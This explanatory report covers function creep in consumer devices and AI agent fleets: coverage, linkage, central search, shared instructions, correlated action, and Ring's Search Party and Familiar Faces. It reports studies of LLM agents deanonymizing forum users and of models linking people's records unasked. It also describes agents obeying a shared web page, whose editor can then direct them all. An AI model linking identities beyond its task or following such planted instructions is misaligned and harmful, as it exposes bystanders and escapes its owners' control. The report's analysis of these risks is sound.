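# How consumer AI deployments drift into capabilities nobody authorized

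## What it means for a system to gain functions nobody approved

A household buys a video doorbell to see who is at the front door. The company later adds an app feature that responds when a neighbour reports a lost dog, using software to check footage from participating outdoor cameras nearby for an animal that looks like it. Amazon offers such a feature, called Search Party, for its Ring cameras across the United States, and according to Consumer Reports it is on by default. The buyer agreed to a doorbell, but it is harder to say whether they also agreed to join a neighbourhood search network. The people who walk past the cameras did not agree to the doorbell or the network.

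Scholars of surveillance and technology law use the term function creep for the spread of a system from the use people accepted it for to other uses, without a new decision by those affected. Nearly every case involves the same parties. The owner is the person who bought or installed one device, or set up one AI agent, and agreed to its terms. (An AI agent is an AI model that acts for someone through tools such as email, a browser or a payment account.) A fleet is all the devices or agents of one kind in use, whoever owns them, and the operator is the company or group that runs the service connecting them. A bystander is someone who is affected by the fleet but agreed to nothing, such as a courier or the family across the street.

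An aggregate function is something many devices or agents can do together that no single one can do. For example, hundreds of doorbell cameras can follow a person across a town, though each records only a stretch of pavement. A particular function is authorized when someone who is entitled to decide, and who knows what it does, decides to allow it. Ordinary consent often falls short of this standard. An owner who accepts terms about "improving our services" has not decided on any particular function. An engineer who switches a feature on may know exactly what it does but not be entitled to decide for the people on the street.

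### Koops's definition

Hundreds of publications use the phrase "function creep" every year, mostly without analysing it. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), Bert-Jaap Koops, a professor of regulation and technology at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, defines it as a certain kind of change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data. The change has to be "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

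A system's "proper activity" is what it is supposed to do, which is narrower than what it can do. For example, people buy a video doorbell for other reasons, even though its recordings could always have been used to log when the neighbours come home.

"Transformative" means a change in kind. A sharper lens improves what a camera already does, but being able to run a single request against every camera in the district is a new function, even if the cameras themselves stay the same. Koops argues that such a change only looks linear, like one more added feature.

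A system can change "imperceptibly" even when its operator announces the new feature in a television advertisement. In the abstract for Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, Koops attributes the problem to people not acknowledging the change as transformative, so they never hold the discussion that a transformative change calls for. Koops also uses this lack of acknowledgement to distinguish creep from innovation, since both change what systems do.

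Swedish surveillance law expanded publicly at every stage, as Markus Naarttijärvi documents in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). In the early 1970s Sweden allowed preventive phone-tapping of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom it could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. In the late 1980s a parliamentary committee considered widening the rule but declared further exceptions "out of the question". Sweden widened preventive surveillance anyway in 2007, and the government cited the old law as proof that the new one was nothing unusual. A 2012 law gave law enforcement agencies access to stored communications metadata, including the past locations of phones, whenever the data might be particularly important in preventing or detecting certain crimes. The agencies needed no specific level of suspicion, and until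 2019 they approved their own requests. Throughout, legislators repeated almost word for word an old assessment that metadata was much less sensitive than the content of calls, although metadata had grown from a list of dialled numbers to a minute-by-minute record of someone's movements.

The remaining term, "contestable", describes a change that people could reasonably dispute. "Therewith" ties the dispute to the rest of the definition: those affected have grounds to reopen the matter because a change of kind went unacknowledged. A contestable change isn't necessarily bad, and finding lost dogs is a good thing to do. On Koops's account, someone who calls a change function creep is demanding a debate about it, and the new use may well survive that debate.

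Definitions of function creep vary. Wisman (2013), in *Purpose and function creep by design*, limits "function creep" to technology put to a new use and uses "purpose creep" for data collected for one goal that serves another. The two usually occur together in a connected device, so this report uses "function creep" for both. The term here also includes the linking of separate systems, which *Function creep and privacy*, a publication of the Dutch research centre WODC, counts as creep by itself when the systems had different functions.

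Some changes fall outside the concept of function creep. Naarttijärvi describes "safeguard rollbacks", in which the purpose of a surveillance power stays the same while the protections around it weaken. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) similarly argues that function creep does not explain how a system can keep its official role and still shift steadily in one direction. Anyone reviewing a product should therefore check what it does now as well as whether its stated purpose has changed.

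### Whether creep is an exception

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, published a lexicon of AI terms whose entry on function creep disagrees with Koops. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Arif Kornweitz argues that creep is the "modus operandi" of algorithmic systems, although most writers treat it as a departure from how these systems normally work. Developers build face recognition and similar software so that others can repurpose it, which makes the ability to take on new functions a core feature. A model that classifies tents in satellite images can estimate the population of a refugee camp, but the model doesn't determine who wants that estimate or why. Kornweitz argues that the belief that a designer can control later use allows creep to happen.

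*If we're serious about technology, we need to stop creeping around* (2017), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, describes a similar pattern in consumer products. In this "inverted function creep", companies design for the widest possible use from the start and collect as much as they can under the broadest terms they can write. Its example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the home it cleans. The chief executive of iRobot, which makes the Roomba, spoke of the "entire ecosystem" of services that such maps could support once users allowed sharing. On this view, the original purpose was only the first of many uses and was never a limit on the others.

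Kornweitz's most striking case involves no new processing. The United Nations World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on people who receive aid, announced a partnership to streamline logistics with Palantir, an American data-analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector. The Programme said Palantir had no access to that data, but Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of feeding information to American agencies and would retaliate. By Koops's definition this was not function creep, because the system's activity had not changed. Kornweitz counts it as creep because a merely possible use had put people in danger. That stretches the word a long way, but the case does support the narrower point that people can have reason to fear a possible use of a system before it happens.

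The two positions are closer than Kornweitz allows. Koops's definition covers how a change escapes discussion, not how often that happens. Kornweitz also reports that Koops recommends regularly assessing what a system is doing, which would be odd advice if creep were rare. And the claim that all algorithmic systems creep doesn't help anyone tell a welcome new use from an unwelcome one. Bits of Freedom noticed this difficulty, since the usual definition of creep also fits artists and hackers who put old tools to new uses. The cases worth worrying about are those in which the people affected did not decide on the change.

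The disagreement affects when review should begin. If creep is an exception, a developer can write down a purpose, ship the product and look again when somebody reports a departure. If creep is normal, the written purpose is weak evidence of what a fleet will be doing in five years, so the developer has to ask before launch what else the fleet could do and who would want it to. An unapproved use also becomes harder to excuse as unforeseeable. It is safer to assume that creep is normal for connected consumer devices, which operators routinely update after sale. Kornweitz is also sceptical of the legal remedy, purpose limitation, which bars using data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one. It is often unclear which purposes are incompatible, and the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies can override the rule.

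### How an unapproved function arrives

In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen contrast two explanations of creep. In one, surveillance technology spreads through society by its own logic. In the other, inventive users drive the spread. A reviewer can do little with the first explanation because it leaves nobody to question. It is more practical to ask how a given function got into a given fleet, which can happen by three main routes.

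The operator may add the new function. Suppose a company sells a baby monitor that listens for crying. Two years later, an update uses the same microphones to count coughs, and the company starts selling a weekly map of respiratory illness by postcode. Health officials might be delighted with the map, but the parents bought the monitor to hear when their baby cries.

An outsider can give a system a new function. Suppose a maker of robot lawnmowers stores camera images so that the machines can learn to avoid flowerbeds, and a burglar uses a stolen staff password to sort the gardens by how long it has been since anyone appeared in them. The outsider can also be the police, acting within the law. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes how American states built prescription-monitoring databases as tools for prescribers and later passed laws opening them to law enforcement, so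 that in many places the same data now serve criminal investigations.

A function may also arise from interaction, without anyone deciding on it. Suppose ten thousand households tell their AI agents to buy heating oil before the price goes up. The agents run on the same model and read the same forecast, so they all order on the same evening. The price jumps, and the agents treat the jump as a reason to order more. Each household authorized a purchase, but nobody planned or authorized a run on the local supply. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole that none of its parts shows individually, and distinguishes it from mere accumulation. Not every aggregate function is emergent in this sense, because an operator can plan some of them, such as a camera search, in detail.

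The evidence for this last route is thinner than for the other two. The best-known precedent is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading programs reacted to one another. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies concluded the high-frequency programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Those programs were simple by present standards. In February 2025, the same researchers knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed a collective agent that posed an obvious risk, and they called discussion of it necessarily speculative.

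One route can also lead to another. Once an operator builds a search tool for a harmless purpose, the police can request it and an intruder can steal it.

### Four questions to put to any case

The definitions reduce to a test that a reader can apply to a product, a news story or a proposal:

1. Who agreed?
2. To what did they agree?
3. What does the whole now do?
4. Who decided that it should?

Answers to the first question usually name owners and no bystanders. The second needs an answer in the words the person would have used at the time ("to hear the baby cry"), because the operator's legal terms are often broad enough to cover anything. The third is about the fleet, so even an accurate description of one device does not answer it. A good answer to the fourth names a person or body that was entitled to decide and knew what the function does.

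In the baby-monitor case, the parents agreed to cry detection, but the fleet now maps illness because a product team decided that it should. One can ask whether the team was entitled to decide that without the parents. In the lawnmower case, the burglar decided, although the operator had earlier chosen to keep the images and to let a staff password open all of them. In the heating-oil case, nobody decided, so the fourth question has no answer. When that happens in a real case, there is no decision to appeal against and perhaps nobody watching, so preventing harm depends mostly on testing the agents together beforehand.

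### Why the harms could be large

Function creep belongs in a threat model, an account of who could cause harm and how, because the capability exists before anyone has debated it. By the time a legislature or town council asks whether it wants a network that can find any person on any street, the cameras are installed and the service that connects them is running. Finding people then takes only a change to the software or to the list of people allowed to send it requests. The operator can make that change, and so could a company that buys the operator, a government with a legal order or enough pressure, or an intruder with the right credentials. None of them has to persuade each camera owner again. Wisman warned in 2013 that connected devices would let authorities do more than watch, since a meter or car that accepts remote commands also lets someone cut off the power or stop the engine.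 AI also removes the labour of making sense of what the devices collect. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a statement that The Spokesman-Review dates to 26 February 2026 that powerful AI can assemble scattered and individually innocuous data into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale. He added that where such surveillance is legal in the United States, it is because the law has not caught up. Most function creep will never come near this, and much of it will be useful or merely irritating, but a camera network that can search for a dog may need only a different request to search for a dissident.

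## How separate consents add up to a new capability

An owner who agrees to one camera or one AI agent decides about that device alone. The fleet gains further capabilities when its devices combine, which can happen in five ways. Coverage is the combined reach of many scattered sensors. Linkage joins records about the same person from different sources. A central search runs one request against many owners' data at once. A shared instruction is a message or file that many agents fetch and follow, so its author can direct them together. Correlated action is many agents doing the same thing at once because they share a model, a prompt or an input.

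### Coverage

In a hypothetical town, one house in ten has a camera facing the pavement, and each camera records half of the people who walk past it. The chance that any given house records a passer-by is therefore 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. If someone walks past 40 houses, the chance that none of them records the person is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one does is about 87%.

If half the owners opt out, the chance per house falls to 2.5%, but the walker's chance of being recorded at least once falls by only about a quarter, to 1 − 0.975^40, or about 64%. To bring that overall chance down to 10%, about 95 of every 100 owners would have to opt out.

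Tracking someone takes at least two sightings, because one gives a place but no direction. The chance of exactly one sighting is 40 × 0.05 × 0.95^39, about 27%, and subtracting that from 87% leaves about 60% for two or more. If half the owners opt out, that falls to about 26%. Opting out therefore reduces the chance of being tracked more than the chance of being seen, though the network could still follow about one walk in four. The manufacturer could reduce both chances more by masking every camera's view at the garden gate, and the last row shows the effect if each camera then caught only one passer-by in 50.

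| Invented town, walk past 40 houses | At least one sighting | Two or more sightings |
|---|---|---|
| All camera owners take part | 87% | 60% |
| Half the owners opt out | 64% | 26% |
| All take part, but each camera catches 1 passer-by in 50 | 8% | 0.3% |

The calculation assumes that whether one house records the walker has no bearing on whether the next one does, but real cameras cluster. If half the town's streets had cameras on 20% of houses and the other half had none, the average would still be 10%, but a walk entirely on streets with cameras would have a 98.5% chance of being recorded, and a walk entirely on the others would have no chance. Darkness and heavy rain also make many cameras fail together. The 87% figure therefore shows how quickly small chances add up, but it is a poor forecast for any particular street.

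Measurements on real fleets show the same quick rise. *Quantifying the sensing power of crowd-sourced vehicle fleets* (O'Keeffe, Anjomshoaa and colleagues, 2018) estimates how much of a city a few taxis would scan if they carried sensors. Its formula averages 1 − (1 − p)^n over all street segments, where p is how popular a segment is with taxis and n grows with the number of taxis and the distance each one drives. The formula fitted taxi data from nine cities. Ten random taxis pass through a third of Manhattan's street segments in a day. In the cities with data on individual vehicles, about 5% of the taxis covered half of the segments that taxis ever visit, but covering 80% of those segments took about 65% of the taxis, because some streets get very little traffic. *RoboSense* (2026) applies the same formula to fleets of driverless taxis used as traffic monitors.

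The phones people carry are also sensors. *Quantifying Surveillance in the Networked Age* (Radaelli, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2018) estimated what an app could learn by noting which other phones were nearby. If 1% of Londoners had the app on their phones, its developer could locate about 56% of the people in the city, rising to 84% if 10% had it. These numbers are rough because the study extrapolated them from the movements of about 600 students in Copenhagen.

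Coverage requires devices along the routes people use and records of place and time that someone can pool. Limiting what each device senses prevents this coverage, as the masked cameras show, and protects bystanders without requiring anything of the owners.

### Linkage

A pooled set of sightings may still not identify anyone. Linkage adds a name by matching details in a nameless record to the same details in a source that has names. Very few details are needed when the data is about location. Thousands of phones may be near a certain mast at eight on a Monday morning, but far fewer of them are also near a certain office at one o'clock, and perhaps only one of those is near a certain swimming pool on Thursday evening.

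Researchers measure this effect as unicity, the share of people who can be singled out by a given number of random points from their trace, each point being a place and a time. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) measures unicity in three months of phone records from one million people, accurate to roughly a square kilometre and an hour. Two points singled out 69% of the people, three points 93% and four points 98%. An earlier study of 1.5 million people found that four points singled out 95%.

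Four points may single out most people even in much larger datasets than these, despite the objection that a bigger crowd would hide them. A critic had calculated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested the critic's method on their own data. Using a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the true figure was about 70%. Their own model estimates that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. The lower bound they could prove is much weaker, at 22%, although it rises to 87% with a fifth point. Results also differ by place. In phone data from the Chinese city of Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points single out nearly 75% of people, and that the share levels off near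 80% as points are added.

To put a name to a unique trace, somebody still has to find the same places and times in a source that includes a name, such as geotagged posts. For most of the internet's history, this was slow work for a skilled person, which protected nearly everyone who was not worth the effort.

Language models have made it cheap to identify people from their anonymous posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In a larger test, the team tried to match LinkedIn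 profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set cautiously enough that 99% of its matches were right, their system found 45.1% of the true pairs, while an adaptation of the best-known older method found 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who guard their anonymity would be harder to find than those test subjects, who had never hidden who they were. People who have written more are easier to find. When the team tried to match users across film forums from their opinions of films alone, it found 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, at 90% precision. The models read and compare text for a few dollars, so an attacker no longer has to choose a target worth the effort. The researchers do not argue that the models notice anything a good investigator would miss.

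Removing names from a text often fails to hide who it describes. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people and asked AI models to identify the person behind each. The five best set-ups identified 47% to 48% of them, averaging between 41 and 258 seconds per interview. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, organisations and other entities in 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of these, because ordinary phrases about a job, a project and a span of years revealed who it was. All the subjects had put their identities online themselves, so these rates do not describe the general population. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model did not choose them, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

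Models sometimes link records when nobody has asked them to, which is the finding closest to function creep. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models two small tables, one without names, that had exactly one person in common. They then asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 linked the person's records anyway in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of clue, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 0% to 25%. The match was easy to find with ten rows per table, so these rates reflect the models' inclination more than their skill. An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's average linking rate from 77% to 7% and only slightly lowered its success at the business task. But when the user asked it to find a named person, the same instruction cut its task success from 99% to 45%.

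Two sources can be linked to identify a person if that person appears in both, the details overlap, one source includes a name, and the population is small enough for the technique. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) predicts that a technique that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 would be right only about 21% of the time among 10,000. Identification from location traces and face images has stayed accurate in large populations, but identification from writing style or the list of apps on a phone has not. Success in a small trial is therefore weak evidence that a technique will work in a large population, unless someone has also estimated how its accuracy scales.

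Organizations can prevent linkage by no longer keeping or releasing a separate record for each person. A city that wants to know how busy a square is can store hourly counts instead. Making the places and times in individual records less precise is much less effective. Farzanehfar and colleagues cite earlier work in which this lowered the risk only slowly.

### Central search

Searching ten thousand cameras is a nuisance if you have to ask each owner for footage. If the footage sits in one system, a single request can cover all of it, as when Ring's Search Party looks for a lost dog.

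The larger Hacker News test by Lermen and colleagues shows how such a search works. A language model condensed each account into a short profile. Software converted each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar profiles, and stored it in an index. It converted the request the same way, and the index returned the 100 closest accounts. One model then picked the most likely match, and a stronger model checked that choice against the original request. At 99% precision, the index alone found 4.4% of the true pairs, and adding the two models raised this to 45.1%.

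An index of this kind does not depend on what people will later search for, and engineers can build one from descriptions of video clips as easily as from forum posts. A system built to find a dog can therefore also find a person.

Searching everyone's clips also produces many false matches. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network holds a million clips and 100 of them show the person sought. The software flags 90% of the right clips and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It returns 90 correct clips and about 1,000 wrong ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right, even though the software looks very accurate in a test on single clips. Before AI, somebody had to look through those results. The expense discouraged casual searching, and the reviewer might have asked what the search was for. A model can now do the review for very little money, which removes both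 checks.

To run a central search, one party must be able to read many owners' data or run software wherever that data is stored. Encrypting each owner's footage with a key that only the owner holds prevents the usual kind of search, because the operator cannot index clips it cannot read. However, the operator can still send the search to the cameras and have each one report back.

### Shared instruction

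Sending work to the devices requires a channel through which one party can reach them all. Most connected products have one, since they download updates and settings from the operator. With AI agents, ordinary text can also serve as a channel, because an agent can treat it as instructions. If many people's agents check the same web page every few hours and do what it recommends, whoever edits the page directs all of them. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has a scheduled "heartbeat" that makes such regular checks possible.

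A field experiment with heat pumps shows how much a single command can do even when the devices are simple. In *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems* (2018), researchers throttled the heat pumps of 74 buildings for an hour to reduce the load on the grid. When they released all the pumps at noon, the buildings reheated at the same time and demand rebounded to a peak of 64.8 kW. When they staggered the releases in a second run with the same buildings, the peak stayed below 32.6 kW. The command to each pump was harmless and nearly the same in both runs. The peaks differed because of the timing across the group, which no single household could have seen.

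A shared instruction works only if many devices fetch from the same source, obey what they find without a person checking it, and have the power to act on it. Requiring the owner's approval for each new instruction removes the second condition. This protects against an instruction that looks wrong by itself, such as one telling the agent to empty an account. It helps much less against one that looks sensible in each home and causes trouble only when thousands follow it, because each owner sees only one copy. To catch that kind, the operator or whoever else can see the whole fleet has to release the instruction in stages and watch the result.

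### Correlated action

Agents can also act together without a common command, as the heating-oil buyers did. Even a slight tendency to do so matters in a large fleet, because the agents' actions add up.

Let each of N agents take an action of varying size, such as the amount of oil it orders in a day. Write σ² for the variance of one agent's action, a measure of how widely it swings around its average, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents, where 0 means that they vary independently and 1 means that they move in step. The variance of the total is the sum of all the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair of agents. There are N individual variances, each equal to σ². There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, each with a covariance of ρσ². Adding them gives

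Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If the agents are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is Nσ². With 1,000 agents and a correlation of just 0.05, the factor in brackets is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51, so the variance is about 51 times that of the independent case. The typical swing is the square root of the variance, so it is about seven times that of the independent case.

Suppose one agent's daily oil order typically differs from its average by 10 litres. For 1,000 independent agents, the total typically differs from its average by about 316 litres, because high and low orders mostly cancel out. If the agents' orders have a correlation of 0.05, the total deviation is about 2,260 litres. As an independent fleet grows, the deviation per agent shrinks towards zero, but in the correlated fleet it never falls below σ√ρ, here about 2.2 litres. With a million agents, the correlated fleet's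 total deviation is more than 220 times that of an independent fleet.

A developer who tests agents singly or in pairs could easily miss a correlation of 0.05, because two agents side by side would look unrelated. The formula assumes that every pair has the same correlation, and it gives the size of a swing but not whether anything breaks. Finding the value of ρ for real AI agents would take experiments on how alike they act.

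Electric cars provide the best evidence from consumer devices. Where households pay an hourly electricity price, smart chargers run during the cheapest hours, so every charger in the street runs at the same time. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, reviewed 44 studies of the effect on local grids, and nearly all found a new peak in demand. One was a randomised trial with 202 car owners in Alberta, Canada. Researchers paid some drivers to charge at off-peak times, then calculated what would have happened if every ten cars had shared a transformer. Off-peak overloads rose by 133%, and total overloads more than doubled. When a manager scheduled the cars instead, overloads fell by half.

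Hirth argues that most simulations exaggerate the problem because they hold the electricity price fixed while millions of cars respond to it. He simulated 100 German households, half with cars that charged, and sometimes sold power back, according to the price. When the price did not respond to the cars' charging, the neighbourhood's peak demand rose by 260%, after allowing for higher overall consumption. Once the price rose in the hours when many cars charged, they spread out their charging and the increase was 5%.

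This is a serious objection to the gloomier accounts of correlated action, since a price that reacts to a crowd can disperse it. But the dispersal depends on the whole country's cars moving the price. When Hirth kept the neighbourhood as it was and cut the national fleet to a quarter, the local peak rose by 78%. His model also assumes that electricity retailers correctly anticipate what the cars will do, and he notes that anecdotal evidence suggests they do not yet. An agent that treats a rising price as a reason to buy sooner also makes the crowd larger, as in the heating-oil case. Anyone assessing a fleet of purchasing agents therefore needs to know whether price changes spread their purchases out or bunch them together.

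Correlated action requires a common cause, enough agents to matter, and a resource that cannot absorb them all at once. Differences between the agents disrupt it, and the simplest difference to add is a random delay. In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* already require home chargers to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds by default. This spreads a sudden jump in demand over ten minutes, but it does much less to lower the peak, since many cars charge for longer than that and will still overlap. The regulations also require chargers to allow delays of up to 1,800 seconds and to let the maximum be adjusted remotely. Remote adjustment is sensible engineering, but it makes the protection against correlated action depend on a shared instruction.

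### Why opting out protects so little

An owner who opts out removes one device from the fleet. The other devices can still record that owner, and a bystander has no setting to change. Economists would call this an externality, a cost or benefit that a deal between two parties creates for someone outside it.

People who share their personal data can also reveal information about others, because people resemble and deal with one another. If nine of the ten households in a terrace share their heating data with an energy company, the company can estimate how well the tenth house is insulated and roughly what it costs to heat, because the houses are alike. The tenth owner's refusal to take part therefore protects very little. The owner also loses most of their bargaining power, because the company would now pay hardly anything for that household's data.

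Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) extend this to the whole market in *Too Much Data*. When others have already revealed someone's information, that person has less reason to guard it, so they accept a lower price for it, and what they share reveals more about everyone else. Data prices end up low, and people share more than is good for them. Competition between platforms does not correct this and can make it worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that this can happen without anyone being ignorant or careless, because once others have disclosed so much, a low price for one more person's data is rational. Better consent forms would therefore do little to fix the problem.

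Sharing data can also benefit others, as when one driver's location helps the next driver avoid a traffic jam. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) allows for such benefits and traces the problem to the fact that a platform does not have to compensate a person for what other people's data reveals about them. The gap between what data is worth to society and what platforms pay for it widens as the number of consumers grows, so the problem is worst in the largest fleets.

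Phone networks show how far one person's exposure can spread. Radaelli and colleagues studied a month of calls and texts among 1.4 million customers of one provider. An observer who can see only the communications of a random 1% of customers sees about 2% of all the traffic, since each call has two ends. If the observer can also see the communications of everyone those customers were in touch with, the share rises to as much as 46%. A customer who avoided the observer would still have about 36% of their own calls and texts exposed. Radaelli and colleagues describe this as a problem of group privacy, because each person's privacy depends on the choices of everyone they deal with.

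Opting out is weaker against some mechanisms than others. In a strongly correlated fleet, halving the number of agents roughly halves the typical swing, so each owner who leaves reduces it roughly in proportion to their share of the fleet. The first owners to opt out do the least to reduce coverage and linkage, and few owners will give up a useful feature for so small an effect.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that a remedy has to act on the inference itself, and names three candidates: purpose limitation that forbids the inferential use, collecting less data, and differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to a system's answers. Differential privacy fits this problem badly because it guarantees that an answer would be almost the same with or without any one person's record, while the tenth household in the terrace never supplied a record and the company's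 estimate comes from its neighbours. Collecting less data from the other nine households would make the estimate less accurate. A rule against using heating data to judge households that did not share it would cover the tenth directly, if someone can check how the company uses its estimates.

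## Home cameras that became a neighbourhood search network

Ring, which Amazon owns, became known for doorbell cameras that people bought to catch parcel thieves and see who was outside. Krishnamoorthi (2026), a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the company that about 10 million Americans have one, a figure from 2023. Over roughly ten years, Ring has given the police ways to ask for the footage, let neighbours search it for lost dogs, and added face recognition. Most of these changes were to software, so they reached cameras already on people's walls.

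### Sharing with the police

Ring was courting police departments with giveaways as early as 2016, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group. 404 Media's *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet* describes an arrangement in which police promoted Ring's doorbells to residents, and Ring gave police a system for requesting footage from individual users without a warrant. Police could also read Neighbors, the feed in Ring's app where people post about crime and missing pets. A Ring spokesperson told The Markup (2023) that both users and public safety agencies could see every post and comment.

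Ring scaled back its police partnerships after heavy criticism, and EFF reports that Ring claimed to have ended warrantless access in 2024. Soon afterwards, the company made agreements with Axon and Flock Safety, which sell technology to police, so that officers could again ask owners for footage.

Police now ask for footage through a channel called Community Requests. A police force posts a request about an active investigation, and owners can send particular videos or ignore the request. Ring makes every request public. Ring's best example is from Providence, Rhode Island, where police asked for footage after a shooting near Brown University in December 2025. Within hours, 7 neighbours had shared 168 videos, according to a statement by Ring (2026). One video revealed a new witness, who helped lead police to the suspect's vehicle.

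This is a serious benefit, and it came from owners who chose to help. The police could send their question to a whole neighbourhood, but someone in each house still had to read it and find the right clips.

### How Search Party works

Ring launched Search Party in October 2025, after Amazon had shown it at its annual devices event in New York. Smith (2025), in *Lost Dog?*, reported that Jamie Siminoff, Ring's founder and chief executive, told the crowd that people had made over 1 million posts about lost or found pets on Neighbors. Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*, the company's help page, gives the steps of a search:

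1. Someone posts a photo of a missing dog in the Ring app and starts a Search Party. In the United States, this person does not need to own a Ring camera.
2. AI software looks for a match in recordings from participating outdoor cameras nearby. Indoor cameras take no part.
3. If the software finds a possible match, the camera's owner gets an alert with the photo of the missing dog and the footage from their own camera.
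4. The owner ignores the alert or shares the footage with the neighbour.
5. The search ends after a few hours unless the person who started it confirms that they are still looking.

Ring sends nothing to the neighbour automatically, according to its FAQ, and owners can mute the alerts. But the owner gets a choice only at step 4, after the software has examined the recordings. Because the feature is on by default, an owner may first learn of it from an alert, or may never learn of it if no passing dog resembles a missing one.

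To opt out, an owner opens the Control Center in the app, selects Search Party and turns off "Search for Lost Pets" for each camera. Krishnamoorthi counted six steps and called the design confusing, while Engadget's *Here's how to disable Ring's creepy Search Party feature* called opting out fairly easy. The number of steps probably matters less than whether owners know the setting exists. As the coverage calculation showed, a few owners opting out does little to protect passers-by.

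The same menu has a switch for Fire Watch. When Watch Duty, a non-profit that monitors wildfires, reports a fire nearby, subscribers' outdoor cameras start looking for flames and smoke. Owners can also send snapshots to Watch Duty, but they must agree separately for each fire, and the sharing stops after 24 hours unless they extend it. Fire Watch shows that Ring can add new kinds of detection to cameras that are already installed, and that it can build a permission that covers one event and then expires.

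### Familiar Faces and a search for a person

Familiar Faces, which Ring also announced in autumn 2025, tells an owner who is at the door. The software measures each visitor's face and compares the result, called a faceprint, with the faces the household has named. Popular Science's *How the Ring Search Party feature works* notes that this data stays private to the owner's account.

The camera has to scan strangers' faces too, because it cannot recognise someone as a stranger without checking their face. In written answers that EFF published in November 2025, Ring (2025) said it processes faces in the cloud and does not train its software on the faceprints. It deletes an unnamed profile if the person does not reappear within the customer's video storage period of 30 to 180 days. A courier who calls every fortnight could therefore have a profile on that household's account for years. Amazon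 has elsewhere given the limit as 30 days, according to Ferra.ru's *На Amazon подали в суд за распознавание лиц в дверных звонках Ring* (2026), a Russian-language news report.

EFF also asked whether Ring would seek consent from anyone besides the camera's owner. Ring replied that it expects customers to follow the law, and that a message in the app reminds them that they may need consent before identifying people. That leaves owners to work out biometric law and ask visitors, such as couriers, for consent. A month earlier, Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, had objected that people who walk within range "are not consenting to this". Her comment appears in EPIC's *Amazon's Ring plans to scan everyone's face at the door* (2025).

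Search Party and Familiar Faces each do part of what a search for a person would need.

| | Search Party | Familiar Faces | A search for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software looks for | A dog like the one in a photo | Faces the household has named | A face from a photo |
| Whose recordings | Many households' | One household's | Many households' |
| Who starts it | Anyone with the app, in the US | The camera's owner | A neighbour, the police or Ring |
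| Owner's part | On unless the owner opts out | Owner turns it on | Could be either |
| Who sees a match first | The camera's owner | The camera's owner | The owner, or whoever asked |

To combine Search Party with Familiar Faces, Ring would have to let Search Party accept a photo of a person and match faces instead of dogs, and run that matching on every participating camera, including those whose owners never turned Familiar Faces on. Ring says it keeps customers' face data in isolated databases, so it would also need a way around that separation, such as pooling the faceprints or sending the wanted faceprint to each account and comparing it there. The rest of the process could stay the same, with the owner receiving an alert, looking at the clip and deciding whether to share it.

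These are all changes to software that Ring controls. Familiar Faces already works on Ring's 2K and 4K cameras, so the owners of those cameras would not have to buy or install anything.

Software that can match a dog's coat could probably be adapted to match a red jacket and a blue rucksack, which might be enough to follow someone for an afternoon. This would be cruder than face recognition, but a promise not to use biometrics would not rule it out.

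No evidence has emerged that Ring has built either kind of search. EFF asked whether Ring could identify every camera that had detected a particular face if law enforcement compelled it to, and whether Amazon had discussed this with law enforcement. Ring answered only "No." That is a clear denial about the system as it stood in November 2025, but not a commitment about later versions.

### The email, the advertisement and Flock

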